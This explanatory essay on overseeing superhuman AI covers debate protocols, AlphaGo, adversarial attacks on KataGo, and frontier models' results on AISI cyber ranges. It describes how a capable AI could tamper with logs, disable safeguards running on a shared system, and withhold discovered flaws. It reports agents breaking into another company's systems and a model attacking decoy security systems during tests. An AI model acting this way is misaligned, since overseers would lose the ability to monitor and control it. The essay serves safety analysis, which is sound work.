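Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on trials in which human debaters argued over physics questions before human judges. The researchers changed the rules to counter several dishonest tactics, such as dodging questions and shifting the meaning of words, but they could not counter what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often present a long argument with a fatal error in it, and neither side knew where the error was.

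Factoring is a simple example. In a debate about whether 8,633 is prime, the dishonest debater claims that it has no factor from 2 to 50 and none from 51 to 92. Together these claims would prove it prime, because a number that is not prime must have a factor no larger than its square root. The honest debater disputes the second claim and soon narrows the dispute to 89, which is a factor. The same kind of argument is much harder to refute for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Fast tests show that it is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that one of the claims must be false. But the honest debater would need to know where a factor lies to say which one, and a debater who could do that at every round could factor the number.

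One debater tells the judge that the other's argument contains a mistake but admits that it cannot point to it. A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn that checking a proof about primes is much easier than factoring. They found no similar difference that a judge could use in the physics debates.

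Spot checks do not solve the problem either. If one step in a million is false, a judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Spot checks work much better when the conclusion is robust, meaning that it could be wrong only if many steps were. If a wrong conclusion would require errors in at least a tenth of the steps, 44 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding an error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments small enough or robust enough to check this way, and they believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

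They also gave a reason to expect more trouble as AI pulls ahead. Experts are often right to be confident in judgements that they could not justify to a layperson step by step, because they rely on concepts and experience the layperson lacks. An explanation in the layperson's terms may be so long, and so unlike the expert's own thinking, that even the expert could not find a mistake in it. A wildly superhuman AI could be in the expert's position, with every human judge in the layperson's.

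### A reply, and what it needs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which no longer requires the honest side to locate the error. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability it disputes and say whether the figure is too high or too low. That claim becomes the subject of the next round, and in the last round a human judgement replaces the estimator's figures. When the prover is right about the direction of an error, it earns points in proportion to the error's size, and the estimator loses the same number.

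Suppose the prover makes 100 claims, one of them is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 1% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point and the prover gets almost no reward. If the prover tries this again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one part in 10,000, so it no longer gains much from hiding a flaw that neither AI can find.

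The estimator could abuse this by giving low probabilities to the claims in a good argument, so the method works only for stable arguments. Suppose each smaller claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. The argument is stable to degree *ρ* if its conclusion then has at most a *ρε* chance of changing. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives a *ρ* of 4. An argument that needs all of 100 claims to be true has a *ρ* of 100, since a 1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

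With *d* levels of smaller claims, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a score of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. If a prover gives the right answer only a fraction *c* of the time, some estimator can keep its average score to at most *c*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) plus a small margin. For example, if *ρ* is 4 and there are three levels, the honest prover can expect at least 1/256, while some estimator can keep a prover that is right half the time to little more than 1/512. Training can therefore favour the honest prover, although detecting such a small difference may take many debates.

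*Prover-Estimator Debate*, the online announcement of the method, stresses that the method needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. It tends to reject unstable arguments even when they are correct. Mathematical proofs are an example, because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the AI systems could prove mathematical claims in Lean and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

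The guarantee has other conditions that are harder to meet with a wildly superhuman AI. It covers only questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone could check with the help of human judgements. It is far from obvious that "this output is harmless" has such a proof when people do not understand how the output works. The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller question that its argument relies on. Finally, the human judgements must be sound, which is especially hard to ensure if the AI is wildly superhuman at persuasion.

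The estimator also has to be a strong AI. In the proof, it has somewhat more computing power than the prover and can use the prover's abilities, so the weaker systems that a checker trusts could not serve as the estimator. The extra computing power rises steeply with the number of claims in each step. One factor in the bound is about 33,000 for five claims and more than a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the correct answers in advance, so developers would have to hope that training finds one.

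The 2025 version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects. The first attempt to train language models with the method, on multiple-choice questions about long texts, failed. The researchers who ran it argued that a lack of scale was not the only cause, and that ordinary training does not behave as the theorem assumes.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about some. That may be acceptable if each mistake does little damage and training can correct it later. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, limits part of its argument to such low-stakes settings, and even there the argument requires good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. But a single program that gives an AI control of the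 computers it runs on could do irreversible harm, even if the judge was right about all the others.

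## Why superhuman Go is harmless and some other domains are not

On 10 March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the second of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and try to surround territory and capture each other's stones. On the 37th move, AlphaGo placed a stone in a largely open area on the right side of the board. One commentator double-checked his screens for a mistake, according to Google Arts & Culture, and Lee took unusually long to answer. Lee resigned after 211 moves.

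A professional Go player with the power to veto AlphaGo's blunders might well have vetoed Move 37. The best available experts could not tell whether the move was good or bad, but this put nobody in danger. Go programs have since become much stronger and still endanger nobody. So when an AI is far better than the people checking it, the danger must depend on what the AI is good at.

### Why experts could not judge Move 37

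AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search through possible continuations. One network, first trained on expert games, suggested moves, and the other predicted the winner from a given position. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a retrospective on the project, puts the chance of anyone playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000, which was the program's own estimate of what a human player would do. AlphaGo played the move anyway because its search favoured the positions that followed.

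The commentators could not repeat that search in their heads. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible board positions, and another 174 moves followed this one. Strong players judge a move largely by how much it resembles moves they have seen succeed or fail, and this one looked like nothing they knew. AlphaGo also maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, which is not quite the goal people tend to assume. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points, so a move that gave away points could look like an error while making the win safer. Halfway through the game, the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

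Hindsight only partly helped people judge AlphaGo's moves. A researcher on the AlphaGo team told the University of Toronto that it is generally hard in Go to tell which moves are decisive, so even Move 37's reputation as the winning move is a matter of judgement. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game that looked like a mistake but could have been an effective new idea, and reports that commentators went back and forth about who was winning. People could surprise the program too. Lee won the fourth game with the help of Move 78, which AlphaGo had also given a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

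### How large the lead is

The Elo scale, which the first section used for chess, converts a lead in rating into an expected score. If a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0, a player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score, per game,

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Equally rated players have *D* = 0 and expect half a point each. For a lead of 700 points, −*D*/400 is −1.75, and 10^(−1.75) is about 0.018. The stronger player's expected score is then 1/1.018, or about 98%, and the weaker player wins roughly one game in 57.

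AlphaGo's lead over Lee was probably smaller. Four wins in five games fit a lead of about 240 Elo points, though five games are too few for a precise estimate. Later programs come close to 700. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, played at about 4500 points when it searched 512 steps before each move, compared with 3845 for the top human player. A lead of 655 points gives an expected score of 97.7%.

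This lead harms nobody, because a legal move only adds one stone to the board and sometimes removes others. The rules also determine who wins. Lee resigned, but if he had played on, anyone who knew the rules could have counted the final score without understanding any of AlphaGo's moves.

### Five questions to ask of a domain

We can see which features of Go make it harmless by changing them one at a time. Suppose each stone also opened or closed a gate in a dam. The game would be no harder to play or understand, but a brilliant move could flood a valley. Suppose instead that there was no rule for deciding the winner and everyone accepted whatever result the program reported. Or suppose certain patterns of stones made the referee misread the board. With any of these changes, it would matter a great deal that experts could not judge Move 37.

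Two further features concern the size of the lead and the cost of a mistake. Go leaves a lot of room above the best humans, whereas tic-tac-toe leaves none. And after a bad game of Go, the players clear the board and start again. This gives five questions to ask of any domain:

1. Do its outputs act on the world outside the task?
2. Can people establish success without relying on the AI?
3. Can an output act on the checkers or their instruments?
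4. How far above the best humans can performance go?
5. Can people undo a bad result?

A domain is problematic if a very large AI lead in it could cause serious harm or corrupt the checks. If outputs never leave the task, or if there is no room for a large lead, the domain is safe regardless of the other answers. Independent tests and the ability to undo mistakes make a domain safer, but people can use them only if they know something has gone wrong. An output that acts on the checkers can keep them from finding out, so the third question matters more than its place in the list suggests.

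| Domain | Acts outside the task? | Success clear without the AI? | Can act on checkers or instruments? | Room above the best humans | Can people undo a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | No | Yes, by the rules | No | Large | Yes |
| Formal mathematics | Only if someone applies the result | Yes, if the formal statement is the intended one | Only through a flaw in the proof checker | Probably very large | Usually |
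| Protein design | Yes, once someone makes the protein | For the properties people test | Hardly | Probably large | Sometimes |
| Trading | Yes | Profit yes, fair dealing no | Partly, through prices | Limited by competition and market size | Sometimes |
| Hacking | Yes | A break-in yes, the absence of one no | Yes | Unknown, possibly very large | Often not |
| Persuasion | Yes | A change of mind yes, whether it was for the better no | Yes, directly | Disputed | Partly |
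| Scientific or conceptual argument | Through the decisions people base on it | Only where it makes testable predictions | Yes, by changing what they believe | Unknown | Until someone acts on it |

The entries are rough judgements about whole domains, and individual tasks within a domain can differ. For example, breaking into a sealed-off practice network is much closer to Go than breaking into a bank is.

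Formal mathematics is the domain most like Go because a small program can check a proof that nobody understands. A theorem can still matter outside mathematics. For example, a fast way to factor large numbers would do harm only if somebody used it to break encryption, which is hacking.

A trading AI need not control the measure of its success, since a bank can report its account balance. But the balance does not show how the AI made the money. It may have bought undervalued shares or placed misleading orders to fool other traders. Its trades also move prices, which other people use to judge risk. Still, profits cannot grow without limit, because a trader's large orders push prices against it and competitors copy what works. A firm can also restrict how much money the AI handles, and an exchange can halt trading and sometimes cancel trades.

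In hacking and persuasion, an AI's outputs can directly affect the people and systems that check them. An intruder who controls the computer that stores an activity log can alter the record that would have revealed the intrusion. A persuasive message influences the same judgment a reviewer must use to evaluate it. More evidence may not help in either case, because it would come through the same computer or be judged by the same reviewer.

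### The hard case of protein design

In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), the head of Google DeepMind, describes Move 37 as a sign that AI techniques were ready for real scientific problems. One that DeepMind took up was predicting the shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. Protein design is the reverse problem, in which the designer starts with a job, such as blocking a virus, and looks for a protein that will do it.

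A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. A chain of only 100 amino acids can take 20¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10¹³⁰, so nobody can try them all. An AI might propose a chain unlike anything in nature. Chemists could make it and find that it blocks a virus, withstands heat and does no harm to cells in a dish, yet be unable to explain why it works when thousands of similar chains fail.

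People already accept some treatments on these terms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. Doctors can prescribe drugs they don't understand because trials reveal many harms without any theory of how the drug works. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of including no cases. If such a trial finds none, that is good evidence that the side effect is rarer than one in 1,000.

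The calculation assumes that the harm can appear under the conditions of the trial. If it begins only after five years, a one-year trial will miss it however many patients take part. Most ordinary drugs have no harm of this kind, and those that do have it by chance. But an AI with bad aims could choose, from many proteins that work, one whose harm the usual tests would miss, much as it could exploit the reviewers' shared blind spot in the previous section.

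Protein design can therefore be problematic, but people are in a much better position to check it than to check hacking. A protein in a test tube cannot alter the laboratory's records or argue with the people reading them. People decide whether to make it, how much to make and who receives it. They can treat a few patients first, wait, and stop if something goes wrong. These precautions help much less if the product can spread by itself, or if millions of people need it before a long trial could finish. They also take time, and a developer under pressure may not want to wait.

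### Arguments about safety

Scientific and conceptual argument is a third problematic domain, alongside hacking and persuasion, because people use such arguments to judge whether an AI is safe.

Suppose a developer asks an AI whether a new training method reliably removes hidden bad aims. The AI replies with a theory, several new concepts and experiments that seem to support it. Reviewers work through it for weeks, find no error and accept the conclusion. If the theory is wrong in a way they cannot see, the developer may relax its checks on every system trained with that method, because the AI's output has changed the standard by which reviewers judge later outputs.

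Persuasion can succeed through flattery, pressure or a listener's carelessness. A false scientific argument can overlap with persuasion, but differs because it can also mislead careful people who feel no pressure. Removing the emotional language or hiding who wrote the argument would leave the error in place.

Some scientific claims can be checked by observation. A theory of planetary motion predicts when the next eclipse will happen, and anyone can see whether it does. But questions about AI safety often concern situations that nobody wants to create, such as what an AI would do if it really could take control of its developer's computers. Others depend on concepts such as harm, which no experiment can settle. People then have to rely on expert judgement, and the peer-review experiments and physics debates in the previous section show how much even sincere experts can miss.

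Persuasive arguments are a slower threat than hacking. An argument does nothing until somebody acts on it, and people can later reject an argument they once accepted, as scientists have done with many theories. A developer could also reduce the threat by using an AI's arguments only where they lead to formal proofs or testable predictions. That rule is sensible, but it would exclude much of the conceptual work for which a developer might most want help. Nobody knows how far an AI could surpass people at such work, because fields like philosophy have no measure of skill comparable to Elo ratings in Go.

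### How an amateur beat a superhuman program

Go also offers a reason to doubt that a very strong AI would leave people helpless. In 2022 researchers found a blind spot in the Go program KataGo that let a weak player beat it repeatedly. If superhuman systems have such weaknesses, perhaps people could use them to keep an AI in check.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They could show KataGo any position and see which moves it favoured, but could not look at the numbers inside its network. Their program played about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. Its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

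An earlier attacker exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner, left a few doomed stones in KataGo's much larger territory, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Two people would have agreed that KataGo had won, but under the computer rules used, the territory containing those stones did not count, so the attacker won. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that some Go players doubted this was a real weakness. The attack still shows that even in Go, the written rule for success can differ from what people mean by winning.

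After the researchers blocked that trick, the new attacker found a better one, which also worked under ordinary rules. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it lost the whole ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which it plays well above human level. With ten million steps, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

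The attacker was bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. The Elo formula describes each player's strength by a single number, so it predicts that anyone who loses to amateurs will almost never beat KataGo. The attacker's results contradict that prediction. David Wu, who created KataGo, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

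People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then beat KataGo without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

Wu tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first defence alternated attack and defence training for nine rounds, so that the program learned from many variants of the trick. The second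 was a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the original design was at fault.

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after the first repair | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
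| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from different attackers and search settings, so they do not form a trend. The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that beat the nine-round version 81% of the time won only 4% of games when its opponent searched 4,096 steps, although another attacker still won 42% at 65,536 steps. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack took little computing. Finding the attacks took far more, 18 times as much as the defence in the nine-round experiment. They think training on a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program secure.

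These experiments show that a superhuman system can still make simple mistakes. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but it would be rash to assume that a wildly superhuman hacker had no blind spots. Its checkers, however, might not find them in time. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo to play and analyse games since its release in 2019, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these flaws until their attack in 2022, a delay that did no harm in Go.

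The researchers also had unusually good conditions for their search. KataGo did not change while they attacked it, they could lose as many games as they liked, and they could see from the score at once when something worked. A developer could run a similar search on copies of its own AI, but it would need an equally reliable signal of success, which it doesn't have for a hidden mechanism or a subtly false argument. A trick for beating KataGo also doesn't help anyone understand KataGo's good moves. Pelrine could defeat the program without being able to say whether a surprising move like Move 37 was sound, which is the kind of question a checker has to answer.

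An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to guard against all of them. In these experiments, the superhuman program, KataGo, was the defender. When people and weaker AI systems check a more capable AI, the checkers are the defenders and the capable AI may look for a gap. Gleave and colleagues warn that when an AI is trained on scores from another AI, it may earn a higher score by exploiting the scorer's weaknesses than by doing the task. If a program that loses to amateurs can find a gap in KataGo, a wildly superhuman AI should have less trouble finding one in its checkers.

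## Hacking: why a large lead matters and how far AI has come

Developers rely on software to monitor and restrict an AI. To learn what it did overnight, a developer reads a log that one program wrote and another displays. The permission settings that keep the AI out of the payroll records are also software, as is most of the barrier between a test machine and the internet, unless somebody has physically unplugged the cable. Hacking is the skill of making software do what its owners did not intend, so an AI with a large enough lead in it could defeat safeguards in other fields too, such as the review of its chemistry experiments.

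An intruder who controls the machine that keeps the log can alter the log. The developer could send each entry to a separate computer that never changes stored entries. This protects the entries already sent, but later ones could still be false because the compromised machine writes them.

Developers usually combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. But if the safeguards all run on one operating system, an AI that takes control of that system can disable them all. If there is a 5% chance that the AI can do this, on average at least 5% of harmful actions will get through, however many safeguards the developer adds on that system. An AI with that control can also hide that the safeguards failed.

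OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards against people misusing the company's model GPT-6 Astra, and against the model itself causing harm by acting without authorisation during development. OpenAI had seen such unauthorised action that summer, when agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

OpenAI then built a test with decoys to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. With production safeguards off, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but control measures have to work even if good behaviour in tests is misleading. The argument therefore depends on what these models can do.

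### Two simulated companies

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network on which the attacker already has a foothold. Reaching the company's protected data takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them all.

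In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10.

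The rise from three to six is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. If the two versions were equally able and nine of their 20 runs succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of the nine by luck about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, so it was probably better.

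Both networks were undefended, with no security staff watching and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. Some people also doubted that the model was a great advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts their argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests, and that its launch led to no catastrophe. The comparison is fair, but GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, so the lack of a catastrophe mostly shows what users did with the safeguarded product rather than what the model can do.

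AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators' work, and software that monitors each computer for attacks. AISI did not deliberately build in a way through these defences. The fullest account of the test is Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

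The models started on a machine connected to the network, without any login details. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research zone and gave them no hints. AISI reported the results on 1 December 2026.

| Range | Model | Complete runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | – | – |
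| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The five-hour figure in several headlines refers to this run.

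Twelve successes in twelve runs support a true success rate of at least about 78% with 95% confidence, because a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 independent runs only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). For 11 out of 11, the figure is 76%. Both figures apply to repeated attempts on a single network, not to how many of 100 different companies the model could break into. Every run also benefited from the same mistake in AISI's setup of the network.

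### The conditions on Zero Energy

The mistake was in the range's router, which let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be unreachable at the start. The models effectively began inside the network, though without login details. AISI plans to correct this and to test models from both outside and inside the network. Nobody yet knows how much lower the success rate would have been without the error.

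The error makes the result less impressive as hacking, but it also illustrates why barriers fail. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's own review had missed the error. Specialists had designed and checked the barrier, but the models went through a gap the specialists did not know about. A developer who relies on a barrier to contain an AI could make the same kind of mistake.

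Several other conditions favoured the models:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks.
- The range ran automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to an intrusion.
- A Windows feature that protects login details was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
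- The goal was narrow, and the models did not have to do anything with the control they gained.

The first condition matters less here than it would in a study of crime. Someone using the public version of Astra would have to get past its safeguards. But those safeguards work partly by making the model refuse, and a developer who is unsure of a model's aims can't count on it to refuse. A test without safeguards comes closer to measuring what such a model could do if it tried.

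The network was also unlike most real ones. It was small, with no real users, none of the old equipment that accumulates in a working company, and no cloud services, which most organisations use to manage logins. These differences don't all favour the models. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the range may be more secure than many live networks, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. But he warns that the test doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

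AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of what the models can do, since better software around them, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve their performance. But the result is not a floor on what they could do to a defended company, where staff might notice the intrusion in the first hour and disconnect the machine.

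Measuring that would require human defenders. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND, argue that tests now need human defenders because AI has become too capable for simpler settings. They add that such tests cost much more and that their results depend on how good the defenders are.

### OpenAI's Critical level and Irregular's tests

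OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach Critical, a formal threshold for hacking ability. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had.

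OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns the first condition. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in web browser software. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both.

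A browser and an operating system are important targets, but two systems are not "many". It is also unclear how much the experts helped in the assessments they led. Zero Energy fits the second condition better, because AISI gave the models only a goal and the models developed their own methods. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI said its findings support the view that both Astra models meet the Critical level. How strongly the findings support this view depends on whether a network with a faulty router still counts as hardened.

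Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, found less dramatic results. Its largest set of tests, FrontierCyber, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
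| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage operations | 27% | 59% |
| Short evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |

Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by how difficult it expected them to be. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Chance could explain some of this if the groups were small. It may also mean that people are not very good at predicting what will be hard for an AI. If so, the lack of any success at the Elite level is less reassuring than it sounds.

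Astra improved greatly at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly at all at evasion. The evasion result is more reassuring, because evasion is presumably the skill that matters most to an AI trying to deceive its checkers. However, the tasks were short and self-contained, so they may be weak evidence of how well Astra could hide a long operation.

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that the ability it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI, however, reported success against a hardened browser and operating system. Both could be right, because "hardened" has no standard meaning, the two organisations may have chosen different targets, and OpenAI's experts may have used the model more effectively. Irregular also found a previously unknown flaw in a common browser with Astra's help, but it had switched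 off the protective barrier that normally contains such an attack. OpenAI says that in its own assessment Astra got through that kind of barrier.

### Faster than a team, or beyond it?

These results show that AI can now do serious hacking work quickly and cheaply. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs cost a median of about $11 an hour, and a developer could start a hundred at once. But an AI is wildly superhuman only if a skilled team with months and good tools could not have done the same work, or could not have understood it.

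The Last Ones can't show such a lead. AISI planted the route through the network, so people understood it before any model found it. The 20 hours it would take a human is an estimate, but even if the true figure were 200 hours, a team with months to work could finish early.

Zero Energy is more interesting because nobody deliberately built in a way to break in. We could judge the model's skill only by letting others try the same system. News reports often compare the few hours the model took to get in with the five months AISI spent building the system, but those are different tasks, and building can take much longer than breaking in.

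The closest thing to a human attempt is the NCSC's review of the design. Diario TI, relying on another outlet's summary, says the review found no complete route to the goal. But reviewing a design is a much weaker test than spending months trying to break into the finished network, and the reviewers may never have seen the faulty router setting. A proper comparison would give several expert teams six months to attack the network, with the same error and the same starting point. They could use weaker models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on its own but might do better with experts directing it. If a team got in after three weeks, Astra's advantage would be speed and cost. That outcome seems more likely, since human attackers already break into company networks, but nobody has published such a trial.

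Human timings are also scarce for AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of them and has only a few timings for the six longest. The longest task should take an expert 12 hours, but a full operation can take weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. So the most careful human comparisons stop at about a day and a half of work, which is too short to reveal an extreme lead that would show only after months.

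People appear to have understood what the models did. On Zero Energy, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, using knowledge of operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, but its staff could describe the work in ordinary technical terms. OpenAI and Irregular are also reporting the flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers, which would be of little use if nobody could understand the flaws.

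In one case, it cost less than £150 for an AI to find a five-step attack that let an ordinary user of a shared computer system reach other people's data. AISI reports that its engineers found the attack "comprehensible but unintuitive". That makes it an example of the mildest case under the team test, where people can follow the output once someone shows it to them. Even so, the engineers thought routine review was unlikely to find it.

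AI may already have carried out attacks that nobody understands and that people have overlooked. This is less likely on a cyber range, because testers can see that a break-in succeeded and would notice if they could not explain it.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure may matter more to a developer than the missing human baseline, because an older model is an obvious choice for a trusted AI to help check a newer one. On Zero Energy, Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so even a modest step between models can separate failure from success on a particular task. Sol might still recognise Astra's attack while watching it, since noticing an intrusion is often easier than carrying one out. AISI's published test did not measure this because it had no defender.

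### Can defenders run out of flaws to fix?

A program of finite length has a finite number of flaws, and defenders can use AI to find and repair them. If they did this thoroughly, even a superhuman hacker might have nothing left to exploit.

Two separate searches of a program give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second search found 24 of the first search's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, there are 50 in total. Together, the two searches found 46, so four remain.

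This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Flaws that neither searcher can notice don't affect the lists, so two weak AI systems could produce almost identical lists for a program in which a stronger one would find dozens more flaws. Irregular saw something like this when Astra found several unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some in widely used software. Better searchers may eventually stop finding new flaws, but Irregular's results showed no sign of that.

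The developer could have the strongest AI search for flaws. People can test each flaw it reports, but they can't confirm that it has reported them all, so an AI with bad aims could report 49 of 50 flaws and keep the last for its own use.

Repairs also take time to reach users. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, and Irregular withheld the details of its discoveries because some of the flaws might still be in systems people use. Programmers keep writing new code and administrators keep changing settings, and either can introduce new flaws. The router error on Zero Energy was in a setting, so no software update would have removed it. Patching is therefore very useful against an attacker with a modest lead, but a developer would never know when they had patched enough to stop an attacker with an extreme lead.

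### Defenders with AI of their own

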